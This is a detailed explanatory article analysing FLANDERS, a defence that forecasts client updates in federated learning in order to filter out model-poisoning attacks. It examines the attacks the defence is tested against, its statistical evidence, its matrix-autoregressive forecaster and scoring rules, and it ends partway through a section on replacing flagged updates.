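# Time-series anomaly detection against extreme model poisoning in federated learning

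## What is an extreme model-poisoning attack on federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and keep to themselves. A central server sends out the current model. Each participant, or *client*, trains it a little on its own data and sends back the result, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and small-business credit ratings at WeBank.

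The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can send any numbers in place of an honest result, which is called *model poisoning*. Many defences compare the updates within a single round and drop or dampen the outliers. The server can also treat the updates as a time series, forecast the next ones and discard those furthest from the forecast. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues describe a filter of this kind, FLANDERS, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, and report that it remains effective even when attackers far outnumber honest clients.

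### One round, and how one client can ruin it

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each *round*, the server picks m of the K clients at random and sends them the global model, which is a list of d numbers called parameters. (Two small networks for reading handwritten digits in that paper had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters.) Each selected client trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, either its new parameters or their change from the global model. The server then combines the updates into the next global model using an *aggregation rule*. The paper's rule, FedAvg, is an average weighted by each client's number of training examples. If an attacker controls b of the K clients, the malicious share is r = b/K.

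Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious fifth client returns 1,000. The average is 200.8, and the model is useless. In a real network, the same thing can happen to every parameter at once.

The attack can also be less crude. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server combines updates with fixed non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any value the attacker chooses. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction.) In the example, an attacker who wants the average to be −3 can send −19. The median would have been 1.0 in both cases, and many robust aggregation rules build on that kind of observation.

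### Honest clients disagree too

People type and photograph different things, so honest updates also differ from one another. Federated data are usually *non-iid* (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that clients' data come from different distributions.

Researchers mostly simulate this by dealing out a public image dataset unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's mix of classes, q, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions:

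q ~ Dir(αp)

Here p is the overall class mix and α sets how similar the clients' mixes are. With a very large α every client has the same mix, and as α approaches 0 each client holds a single class. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients, none of them malicious. In one configuration FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% when the clients' mixes differed most, against 86% for a model trained centrally.

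The FLANDERS experiments use α = 0.5, and so do Zhang and colleagues, but papers write the formula in two ways, so the same α can produce different data splits. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by p, whose ten entries are 0.1 each, so every class gets a weight of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies α by a vector of ones, so every class gets 0.5, and calls the result severe heterogeneity. Two images picked at random from one client belong to the same class about 70% of the time under the first formula, compared with about 25% under the second and 10% with iid data. Gabrielli and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues for their set-up, so they probably used the first formula, which distributes the classes less evenly.

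An honest client whose data is almost all pictures of ships will send an unusual update, so a defence that filters out unusual updates may well remove that client.

### Two meanings of "extreme"

An *untargeted* attack tries to make the model worse on every input. A *backdoor* attack makes the model fail only on inputs with some chosen feature, such as cars with stripes in the background, an example from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). FLANDERS addresses only untargeted attacks, and according to Zhang and colleagues, most model poisoning is untargeted. Such an attack can be useful to the attacker without ruining the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that 85% was possible.

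In the FLANDERS papers, "extreme" refers to the share of clients that are malicious, not the size of their updates. The experiments set this share, r, to 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so at the highest setting 80 of 100 clients are attacking. Even a single attacker can send an extremely large update, like the 1,000 above.

Suppose instead that three of the five clients are malicious and each sends 1.5, while the two honest ones send 0.9 and 1.1. None of these values would look alarming on its own. But the median is now 1.5, the attacker's value, and if any values look out of place, it is the honest ones. This is why defences that compare clients with each other normally require an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still requires one, because a malicious majority can define the dominant behaviour that the server observes.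 A defence that works without an honest majority needs some other reference for comparison, and FLANDERS uses what clients sent in earlier rounds.

### The four test attacks

Gabrielli and colleagues test against four attacks from earlier work. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker sees everything the honest clients send before choosing what to send. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider such access impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might miss the round's deadline.

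*Gaussian noise* adds large random numbers to the parameters. It needs no knowledge of anyone else and makes no attempt to hide.

*LIE* ("A Little Is Enough", also called ALIE) instead shifts each parameter only slightly from the honest average, staying within the spread of the honest clients' values. If many clients make the same shift, the aggregate drifts.

*OPT*, which other papers call the Fang attack or STAT-OPT, uses optimisation to find the update that moves the aggregate furthest from where it would have gone without an attack, while still getting past the server's aggregation rule. It works best when the attacker knows that rule. An attacker who doesn't know it assumes one.

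*Min-Max* (AGR-MM in the FLANDERS papers) does not require the attacker to know the server's aggregation rule. It moves the malicious update as far as possible from the average honest update, while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. The attacker can therefore move it further when the honest updates differ more.

For each attack, Gabrielli and colleagues also report the average *anomaly score* of honest updates and of malicious updates, in experiments where 30% of clients were malicious. The score is the distance between the update a client sent and the one FLANDERS forecast for it.

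| Attack | What the attacker uses | Size of the move | Malicious score as a multiple of the honest score, across four datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | Nothing about other clients | Huge | 100 to 180 |
| LIE | Average and spread of honest updates | Small | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| OPT | Honest updates, ideally also the aggregation rule | As far as the rule lets through | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Min-Max | Honest updates | Up to the honest clients' own spread | 1.3 to 1.7 |

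So only one of the four attacks is extreme in size. A simple cap on the length of updates should weaken it, and catching it is weak evidence that a more sophisticated detector works. The other three are a better test. OPT looks the hardest to detect by length. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, its malicious updates averaged 1.19 in length and the honest ones 1.18.

### How plausible is a malicious majority?

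An extreme attack is hardly plausible on phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, compared the research literature with production systems. Papers on untargeted poisoning typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, they estimated that in practice attackers could control at most 0.1% of clients if they only tamper with training data, and at most 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Gboard had about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. At their estimate of roughly $25 per physical device, the hardware alone would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, but would have to keep it hidden and its code compatible with the app, and would probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's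 developer is more likely to reach a double-digit share, but could probably also take over the server, and then no filter on the server would help.

Even plain averaging still works at these low shares. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%. For FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the paper reports a ten-point loss in its introduction but about two points in its results section, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. These results are consistent with Blanchard and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the bad client takes part in every round. A server that samples a few dozen clients out of thousands will usually pick no attacker when so few clients are malicious.

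Chen and colleagues are somewhat less strict and consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients. They also stress the effect of sampling. If a server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker who wants at least four of those 10 in nearly every round has to control about 70 of the 100. Their survey of 14 federated-learning platforms found FedAvg on all of them and robust aggregation on only three, so most deployments rely for protection on the difficulty of gaining control of enough clients.

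A consortium of banks or hospitals has at most about a hundred members, and all of them take part in every round. An attacker needs only six of ten hospitals for a majority, which sounds more attainable than 500 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues still call model poisoning impractical here, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their systems, and the attacker would have to stay inside several organisations throughout training. They offer no measurements to support this argument, which is about incentives and also assumes that the operator knows who the members are.

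That assumption fails when enrolment is open, because one adversary can register many fake participants (a *Sybil attack*) and easily gain a majority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) simulated this with ten hospitals that jointly predict in-hospital deaths from real patient records. Three robust aggregation rules withstood the attack while the fake hospitals were a minority, but all three failed when fakes made up half the participants and trained on real records with flipped labels. A check on institutional identity kept the fakes out, and performance stayed at its attack-free level even when up to 60% of those trying to join were fake. The check could not stop an accredited hospital from poisoning its own updates.

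A malicious majority is therefore most plausible in a small or open federation that does not verify who joins. The obvious first step for such a federation is to start verifying clients. Gabrielli and colleagues concede that malicious majorities become less feasible with thousands of clients, and they recommend FLANDERS for federations of tens to hundreds.

Their tests also assume an attacker with more control than a fixed majority of clients would give. The attacker picks a new random set of b clients every round, which they argue is realistic because an attacker can compromise a client at any time. But over the 50 rounds of an experiment, even an attacker who picks 20% of the 100 clients each round will control practically all of them at least once. Such an attacker has in effect compromised the whole federation and uses part of it at a time. The 80% experiments are best read as stress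 tests, and even the 20% ones exceed the range that Chen and colleagues consider practical.

### Measuring detection

Three measures describe how well a filter separates malicious updates from honest ones. Suppose 100 clients send updates, 20 of the clients are malicious, and the filter flags 25 updates, of which 15 are malicious.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged updates that are malicious: 15 of 25, or 60%.
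- *Recall* is the share of malicious updates that the filter flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest updates that the filter flags: 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

When many clients are malicious, even a random filter can have high precision and recall. If 80 of the 100 clients are malicious, a filter that flags 80 updates at random will, on average, catch 64 attackers and discard the updates of 16 of the 20 honest clients. Its precision and recall will both be about 80%. When there are no attackers, recall is undefined and every flag is a mistake, so the false-positive rate is still informative but precision and recall are not.

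## Why treat client updates as a time series, and are honest ones more predictable?

A server that keeps old updates can compare each client's new update with its earlier ones as well as with other clients' updates. FLANDERS assumes that honest updates are easier to predict from past updates than malicious updates are.

### From one round to a series

In round t, each of the m selected clients returns a list of d parameters. The server writes each list as a column and puts the columns side by side, which gives a matrix with d rows and m columns:

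Θ(t) = [θ₁(t), θ₂(t), …, θₘ(t)]

Each column of the matrix is one client's whole model, and each row is one parameter's value at every client. One such matrix per round makes a *matrix-valued time series*. *A Byzantine-Resilient Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning via Matrix Autoregression* (Tolomei, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the FLANDERS paper, shows this series as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with d parameters, m clients and T rounds.

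This is simple if the same clients take part every time. If they don't, a history of several rounds needs a column for every client that appeared in any of them. Gabrielli and colleagues call the number of such clients h, which lies between m and K, and fill the gaps with the current global model. In their worked example the server picks four of ten clients per round, first clients 2, 3, 7 and 9, then clients 1, 3, 6 and 9. Over these two rounds h is 6:

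| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 6 | Client 7 | Client 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | global model | update | update | global model | update | update |
| Round 2 | update | global model | update | update | global model | update |

The filling distorts the history, although they call it neutral because the server aggregates only real updates. Client 2 now appears to have trained in round 2 without changing any parameters, which no real client would do.

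Their main experiments avoid this problem because the server selects all 100 clients in every round. If it selected 10 of the 100 at random, a client would have only a 10% chance of being picked again in the next round. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) presents a general theorem that a detector that needs several observations of a client within a fixed window will often not get them when clients take part only occasionally.

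### What a single round leaves out

The client whose photographs are nearly all ships sends an update that looks odd next to the others in every round, but it is probably odd in much the same way each time. A server that keeps past updates can learn that this is normal for that client.

The series also records how clients' updates move together. *Autoregressive Models for Matrix-Valued Time Series* (Chen, Xiao and Yang, 2018), which supplied the forecasting model for FLANDERS, uses the example of four economic indicators measured every quarter in five countries. German growth is related to growth elsewhere and also to German interest rates. Putting all 20 numbers into one list would hide which of them share a country and which share an indicator. In federated learning, the clients correspond to the countries and the parameters to the indicators. Clients' updates move together because all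 clients start each round from the same global model, so when that model shifts, every honest update shifts with it.

There is also a mathematical argument for memory. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, studied rules whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round. Every rule that looks only at the current round is of this kind, including the median. They proved that on some problems an attacker can keep any such rule away from the best model forever, with an error of at least the order of

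δσ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of honest gradients (the directions in which clients want to move the model) and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The attacker hides a small push inside the honest noise and repeats it.

For example, suppose honest clients send numbers that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client sends 1 every time. In a single round, a 1 would not stand out. Over 50 rounds, an honest client's average will usually be within about 0.14 (one standard error) of zero, while the attacker's average will still be 1, about seven standard errors away.

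So a client's history can expose an attacker that no single round would expose. But the attacker in this example is also the most predictable client. Its long-run average gives it away, while a forecaster trained on its past would predict it perfectly. The case for using history is therefore quite strong, but it is not evidence that malicious clients are hard to predict.

The argument also requires the same clients to stay malicious from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of malicious clients can change every round, their bound applies to all algorithms, with or without memory. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) also requires fixed identities for its history-based method. The FLANDERS experiments pick new malicious clients every round. The bound concerns attacks small enough to hide in the noise, so it doesn't rule out FLANDERS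 catching larger ones. But when the malicious clients keep changing, past misbehaviour is weak evidence of who is malicious now. A client's history can still indicate roughly what an honest update from it would look like.

### The predictability hypothesis

Gabrielli and colleagues claim that honest updates are more predictable than malicious ones, because honest training with a suitable learning rate should follow regular patterns until it converges. Tampering would break these patterns.

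They give this reasoning only in words, but a simplified case shows why it is plausible. Suppose an honest client takes one step of gradient descent on its own loss f. Its change to the model is

u(t) = −η∇f(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the global model, ∇f is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A standard assumption, which Karimireddy and colleagues also make, is that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two models. It follows that

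‖u(t+1) − u(t)‖ ≤ ηL‖θ(t+1) − θ(t)‖

If the global model has barely moved since the last round, an honest client will send nearly the same update as last time, but an attacker who makes up numbers does not have to. Real clients take many steps on random batches of data, so this is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

### The mutual-information test

Tolomei and colleagues did not list evidence for the hypothesis among their contributions. The later versions of the paper add a test that follows two clients, one honest and one malicious, through 50 consecutive rounds of training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The malicious client runs each of the four attacks in turn.

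The test measures predictability by *time-delayed mutual information* (TDMI), which is the amount that a value at one time reveals about the value some fixed delay later. For a single parameter with value x in round t and y in round t + δ (δ is now the delay), it is

TDMI = ∫∫ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy

Here p(x, y) is the joint probability density of the two values, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate densities. If the values are independent, the fraction is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0, so the TDMI is 0. The more the earlier value narrows down the later one, the higher the TDMI. For two normally distributed values, it is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9 (using natural logarithms). Unlike correlation, the TDMI also captures nonlinear relationships.

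Gabrielli and colleagues averaged the TDMI over all d parameters for each pair of consecutive rounds, which gave 49 measurements per client. They then used a one-tailed t-test to check whether the honest client's mean was higher, and it was under every attack. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal, was 5.67 × 10⁻³⁸ for Gaussian noise, 6.70 × 10⁻¹⁸ for OPT, 4.20 × 10⁻¹² for Min-Max and 8.33 × 10⁻⁵ for LIE.

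### How much the test shows

These p-values are strong evidence only that these two clients differed on average during one training run. The hypothesis is about honest and malicious clients in general, but the sample contains only one of each. Clients with different data could differ in predictability even if both were honest, and the test has no control for this, such as a comparison of two honest clients or of many pairs. MNIST is also the easiest of the four datasets in the paper, and its model is a small two-layer network.

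The t-test also assumes that the measurements are independent, but they aren't. The measurement for rounds 7 and 8 and the one for rounds 8 and 9 both use the model from round 8, and training changes gradually. If neighbouring measurements had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure, since the paper gives none), the 49 measurements would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The p-value for LIE would then rise to roughly 0.03, above the paper's threshold of 0.01. The p-values for the other three attacks would still be below the threshold.

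Averaging over parameters involves another assumption, that the parameters are independent. Albers and Hripcsak (2011) developed the averaging method for patients' glucose measurements in *Using time-delayed mutual information to discover and interpret temporal correlation structure*. They show that the average over individual series matches the information in the whole collection if the series are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for separate patients. Gabrielli and colleagues write that a model's parameters "should reasonably be independent", but a neural network's parameters are trained together to produce one output. They later note in the same paper that parameters are often correlated, and they drop the assumption for their forecaster. The average still describes how predictable single parameters are, but it leaves out any information that one parameter provides about another.

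I would worry more about how they estimated the densities, which their description of the test does not explain.

In any given pair of rounds, a client supplies only one pair of values per parameter, which is too little to estimate a distribution. The estimate must therefore have pooled values across parameters or across rounds, and these two kinds of pooling measure different things. Albers and Hripcsak warn that TDMI estimates from few points are biased, and that averaging many poorly sampled series does not remove the bias. Their derivation also assumes that the statistical behaviour of each series stays constant over time, whereas training is meant to change the parameters.

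Finally, the test assumes that the server removes every malicious contribution from the global model before each round. Gabrielli and colleagues do this to imitate an ideal version of their filter. The result therefore applies to a federation in which the defence is working. If poisoned updates get through, honest clients start from a damaged model and have to correct it, which could make their updates erratic.

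### Mutual information is not forecast error

FLANDERS filters updates by their anomaly scores, not by mutual information, and the two measures can give different results. If an attacker adds 1,000 to every parameter in every round, the mutual information does not change, because a constant shift preserves the relationship between successive values. Yet the update would be very far from any forecast of honest behaviour.

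The p-values from the mutual-information test are a poor guide to which attacks a forecaster will separate best. The anomaly scores given earlier are more direct evidence, and OPT's malicious scores stood out less from the honest ones than LIE's did, even though OPT had a far lower p-value.

Under the Gaussian noise attack, the average malicious score on MNIST was 211. The attacker adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 10, and FLANDERS examines a sample of 500 parameters, so the noise alone should have a length of about 10 × √500 ≈ 224. The size of the noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the score, and the forecast contributes little to it.

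### Predictable attackers and erratic honest clients

The simplified argument for the hypothesis applies to any client that runs gradient descent on a fixed loss, whether or not it is honest. A client that trains normally on mislabelled data also follows a smooth path, but towards a worse model. Tolomei and colleagues count such data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, so the hypothesis is doubtful for some of the attacks they define. An attacker can also try to make its updates regular. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) does this by keeping each malicious client's updates consistent across rounds.

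Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They expect two successive poisoned models from the same client to be close together, so the second would not look anomalous to a forecaster that had learned from the first. For this reason FLANDERS replaces flagged updates in its history with an earlier update from the same client or with the global model. The filter then requires malicious updates to lie further than honest ones from a forecast of *honest* behaviour, which differs from the original hypothesis. A poisoned update that escapes detection stays in the history and weakens the next forecast.

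Some of the apparent irregularity comes from attackers who switch on and off. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) also assumes that honest clients stay consistent over time, and its attackers poison only every third round. In the FLANDERS experiments with 20% malicious clients, the malicious clients are reselected at random each round, so about 80% of malicious updates come from a client that was honest in the round before. Such a client's updates change abruptly, which a steady attacker's would not.

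Honest clients can also send erratic updates. The bound above allows large changes whenever the global model moves far between rounds, as it typically does early in training. A high learning rate η allows even larger changes, because η appears directly in the bound and also increases how far the global model moves. In the simplified case, doubling the learning rate can quadruple the permitted change in an honest update. Random batches add noise, particularly for clients with little data.

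The bound does not hold if a client's data changes, because the client is then minimising a different loss. A hospital that buys a new scanner, or a phone whose owner starts typing in another language, may send an update that could not have been predicted from its earlier ones. The FLANDERS experiments do not test this case, because each client has a fixed share of a standard image dataset.

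## How does the detector forecast, score and remove updates?

FLANDERS sits between the clients and the aggregation rule. It receives a round's updates, drops some of them and passes on the rest, so a server can combine it with FedAvg or any other rule. From round 2 onwards, the server repeats five steps:

1. It fits a forecasting model to the updates stored from recent rounds.
2. It uses that model to forecast what each client will send.
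3. It scores each update that arrives by its distance from the forecast.
4. It keeps the k updates with the lowest scores and aggregates them into the next global model.
5. It overwrites the flagged updates in its stored history before fitting the model again.

### Round 1 has no forecast

In round 1 the server has no history and cannot score anyone. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using a robust aggregation rule for this round and suggest three. Trimmed Mean averages only the values closest to the median of each parameter. Krum picks the single update that is most similar to the others. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then a form of Trimmed Mean. Once the filter is running, they consider plain FedAvg safe. (Their pseudocode gives FedAvg as an example even for round 1, which would leave that round unprotected.)

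These rules all need an honest majority, so the advice doesn't help in the extreme case that FLANDERS is meant for. Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of picking one. When 80% of clients were malicious and used the LIE attack, it reached only 12% accuracy on MNIST without FLANDERS, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

A poisoned first round also affects later rounds, because the malicious updates enter the history unmarked. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that a client malicious from the start might then get a low score in round 2.

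It is unclear whether the experiments test this. The attack starts in round 1 according to the description of the set-up, but in round 3 according to the caption of a plot of accuracy over time with 80% malicious clients. The experiments use a history window of two rounds, so a start in round 3 would give the forecaster a completely clean history.

### The forecasting model

The forecaster is a *matrix autoregressive model* of order 1, or MAR(1):

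Θ(t) = A Θ(t−1) Bᵀ + E(t)

As before, Θ(t) is the matrix of round t's updates, with parameters in rows and clients in columns. A is a d × d matrix, B is an m × m matrix, ᵀ means transpose (swapping rows and columns), and E(t) is random noise. The forecast leaves out the noise:

Θ̂(t) = A Θ(t−1) Bᵀ

For parameter i of client c, this works out as

Θ̂(t)[i, c] = Σⱼ Σₙ A[i, j] · B[c, n] · Θ(t−1)[j, n]

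where j runs over the parameters and n over the clients. So A describes how parameters influence each other, and B describes how clients do. If B[3, 7] is 0.2, client 7's last update enters the forecast for client 3 with a weight of 0.2. If B is the identity matrix I, each client's forecast depends only on its own last update.

The same A applies to every client and the same B to every parameter, which keeps the model fairly small. With 500 parameters and 100 clients, a round contains 50,000 numbers. MAR(1) needs 500² + 100² = 260,000 coefficients, while a general linear model that predicted each number from all 50,000 in the previous round would need 2.5 billion.

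"Order 1" means the forecast uses only the previous round's updates. A longer history window gives the server more examples for fitting A and B, but each forecast still uses only one round.

Gabrielli and colleagues write the model as AΘB, without the transpose, but their formulas for the best A and B are for AΘBᵀ, the form that Chen, Xiao and Yang use. Putting the fitted B into AΘB would reverse the direction of influence, so the weight meant for client 7 in client 3's forecast would become client 3's weight in client 7's forecast.

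The model also assumes that each column belongs to the same client in both rounds. This holds when every client takes part in every round, as in the main experiments. But in the paper's ten-client example, the first column belongs to client 2 in round 1 and to client 1 in round 2. A server that fitted MAR(1) to these matrices would treat client 1's update as if it came from the same client as client 2's earlier one. Matrices with a column for every recent client would solve this, but Gabrielli and colleagues call for them only when the model's order is above 1.

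### Fitting the model

The server looks for the A and B that would have forecast the stored history best:

minimise Σₛ ‖Θ(s) − A Θ(s−1) Bᵀ‖²

The sum runs over recent pairs of consecutive rounds, and ‖·‖² here is the sum of the squares of all entries in the matrix.

There is no direct formula for both matrices at once, because A and B multiply each other. For a fixed B, though, finding the best A is ordinary linear regression, and the same is true the other way round. *Alternating least squares* starts with some B, computes the best A for it, then computes the best B for that A, and so on:

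A ← [Σₛ Θ(s) B Θ(s−1)ᵀ] [Σₛ Θ(s−1) BᵀB Θ(s−1)ᵀ]⁻¹

B ← [Σₛ Θ(s)ᵀ A Θ(s−1)] [Σₛ Θ(s−1)ᵀ AᵀA Θ(s−1)]⁻¹

These are matrix versions of the formula for the slope in simple regression. The first bracket measures how new updates vary with old ones, and the second measures how the old ones vary. Gabrielli and colleagues print the formulas as fractions, which are ambiguous for matrices because multiplying by an inverse on the left or on the right can give different results. Here the inverse must be on the right.

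The experiments use 100 iterations of these two steps. The resulting A and B are not unique, since doubling A and halving B gives the same forecasts, but only the forecasts matter.

According to the paper, the server can fit the model in round 2 from Θ(1) alone. But the sum requires at least one pair of consecutive rounds, and the history in round 2 contains none. Under the formulas, the server therefore has to wait until round 3 to make its first forecast, or make an assumption until then, such as that clients will repeat their last update.

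### The history is too short to determine the coefficients

A window of two gives the model at most two matrices of 50,000 numbers each to fit, so at most 100,000 observed numbers have to determine 260,000 coefficients. If the window counts stored matrices instead of pairs, there is only one pair and 50,000 numbers. Either way, infinitely many choices of A and B fit the history equally well.

The formula for A also fails because it requires the inverse of a 500 × 500 matrix that has no inverse. The matrix would need rank 500 to be invertible. Each pair of rounds contributes a term of rank at most 100, because there are only 100 clients, so two pairs give a rank of at most 200.

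A common workaround is to use a *pseudo-inverse*, which picks the smallest of the solutions that fit best. But as long as the 200 past columns are linearly independent, almost any B can be paired with an A that reproduces the history exactly. The first step finds that A, which leaves no error for the next step to reduce, so B stays at its arbitrary starting value. If the updates barely change between rounds, the forecast will still be close to the last update. But any difference between the two depends partly on the arbitrary B.

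*Ridge regularisation* is another option. It adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting:

A ← [Σₛ Θ(s) B Θ(s−1)ᵀ] [Σₛ Θ(s−1) BᵀB Θ(s−1)ᵀ + αI]⁻¹

Any α above zero makes the inverse exist and pulls the coefficients towards zero. The formula for B can have a similar term, β.

The paper does not mention regularisation. Its released code is part of Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. The documentation, Flower's *FLANDERS*, lists settings named Alpha and Beta, both 0.0, without defining them. They are probably α and β, because Unicamp's *Flanders* uses the same names for the two regularisation terms. That page is from the University of Campinas in Brazil, and its code looks adapted from Flower's. It sets both to 1 by default, which turns regularisation on.

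If Alpha and Beta do mean this in the released code, the code does not regularise at the documented settings. Software will often return an "inverse" anyway, because rounding turns exact zeros into tiny numbers, but the result is mostly magnified rounding error.

The published anomaly scores suggest that the forecasts were not that bad. In runs with ten clients, the average distance between honest updates and their forecasts was 0.5 to 2.1, depending on the dataset and attack. Spread over 500 parameters, that is a typical error of 0.02 to 0.09 per parameter. So the experiments probably handled the inverse in a way that the documentation doesn't describe. It is hard to judge whether these errors are small, because the paper does not report how large the parameters are.

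Another result suggests that the quality of the fit may not matter much in these tests. Gabrielli and colleagues repeated the detection test, with 80% malicious clients, using 400, 300, 200 and 100 sampled parameters instead of 500. With 100 parameters, there are only 20,000 coefficients for up to 20,000 observed numbers, and the inverse can exist. Precision and recall were perfect at every setting for all four attacks, so the test can't distinguish a well-determined forecaster from a badly determined one. The paper does not include the natural comparison with the simplest possible forecast, which is that each client will send the same update again.

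The code on Unicamp's page comes close to that simple forecast by accident. For the first stored round, it looks up the previous round at index −1, which in Python is the last item in the list, so it gets the last stored round instead. In round 2 it therefore fits Θ(1) to itself and learns roughly that nothing changes. In round 3 it fits one pair of rounds in the right order and one in reverse.

### Scoring and removing

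As a formula, the anomaly score of client c is a squared Euclidean distance:

s(c) = ‖θ_c(t) − θ̂_c(t)‖²

The paper defines the score as the squared distance and, in the next sentence, as the unsquared distance. Both rank the clients in the same order, so the server keeps the same updates. The published averages appear to be unsquared distances, because squared distances would be in the tens of thousands for Gaussian noise.

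For example, suppose four clients train a model with two parameters, and fitting gives A = 0.9I and B = I. The server then predicts that each client will send 0.9 times its last update.

| Client | Last round | Forecast | New update | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, honest | (1.0, 2.0) | (0.90, 1.80) | (0.92, 1.79) | 0.0005 |
| 2, honest | (1.1, 1.9) | (0.99, 1.71) | (0.97, 1.73) | 0.0008 |
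| 3, honest with unusual data | (0.9, 2.1) | (0.81, 1.89) | (0.60, 2.05) | 0.0697 |
| 4, malicious | (1.0, 2.0) | (0.90, 1.80) | (0.90, 1.30) | 0.2500 |

The attacker's first parameter matches the forecast, but its second is off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. With k = 3, the server removes client 4 and averages the other three updates, which gives (0.83, 1.86) if all clients have equal amounts of data. Including client 4 would have given (0.85, 1.72).

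The result depends on k. With k = 2 the server would also discard client 3, and with k = 4 it would keep the attacker. In Flower's settings k is m − b, the exact number of honest clients, which a real server would not know. Gabrielli and colleagues also mention converting the scores to probabilities and keeping every client below a threshold. The number of clients kept could then change from round to round, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

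Client 3's score is about 100 times those of the other honest clients. FLANDERS uses each client's past to make the forecast, but it does not account for how accurate earlier forecasts for that client were. If client 3 had been this hard to predict in every round, its score would still be 0.0697. Dividing each score by the client's usual error would correct for this, but an attacker could then raise its usual error by behaving erratically for a while.

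### Clients without a recent history

A *cold-start client* is one that did not take part in the previous round, so the server has no forecast for it. (A higher-order model would look back further.) FLANDERS scores such a client by its distance from the current global model θ(t):

s(c) = ‖θ_c(t) − θ(t)‖²

Unlike the forecast error, this quantity measures how far the client moved the model during training, which even honest clients are supposed to do.

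In the four-client example, suppose the current global model is (1.0, 2.0), the average of last round's updates. If client 2 had missed the last round, its score would be 0.0738 instead of 0.0008, which would put it behind client 3 even though its update is ordinary. Ranking both kinds of score together can therefore disadvantage new clients when the forecasts are good.

The cold-start rule also favours clients that change the global model very little. A client that returns it unchanged scores 0, the best possible score. An attacker that sends (1.0, 2.1), a small step in the wrong direction, scores 0.01 and ranks ahead of any honest new client that has trained properly.

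Cold starts are common when the server samples clients. In round 3 of the paper's ten-client example, the server picks clients 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of these, only client 3 took part in round 2, and the server flagged its update and replaced it in the history with the global model. Client 2 took part in round 1, but a model of order 1 cannot use an update from two rounds back. So the round 3 scores use no genuine past updates from the four clients being scored, though B may give some weight to other clients' past updates.

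Gabrielli and colleagues write that in federations with thousands of clients or more, where most selected clients have little or no history, FLANDERS turns into a heuristic similar to Krum or Multi-Krum. The cold-start rule is arguably closer to a limit on the length of updates, because it measures only how far each client has moved from the global model, while Krum measures how close clients are to each other. A group of attackers that made identical large changes might get past Krum because their updates would be close together, but they would get high cold-start scores.

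### Replacing flagged updates in the history

The server can replace a flagged update with either the client's previous update or the current global model, but the paper does not specify which one the experiments used.

In the example, client 4's last update and the global model are both (1.0, 2.0), so the two options give the same result. The table shows client 4's score in the next round with and without the replacement, assuming A and B stay the same.

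| Client 4's next update | Score without replacement | Score with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned again: (0.82, 1.20) | 0.0010 | 0.3664 |
| Honest: (0.83, 1.62) | 0.2029 | 0.0373 |

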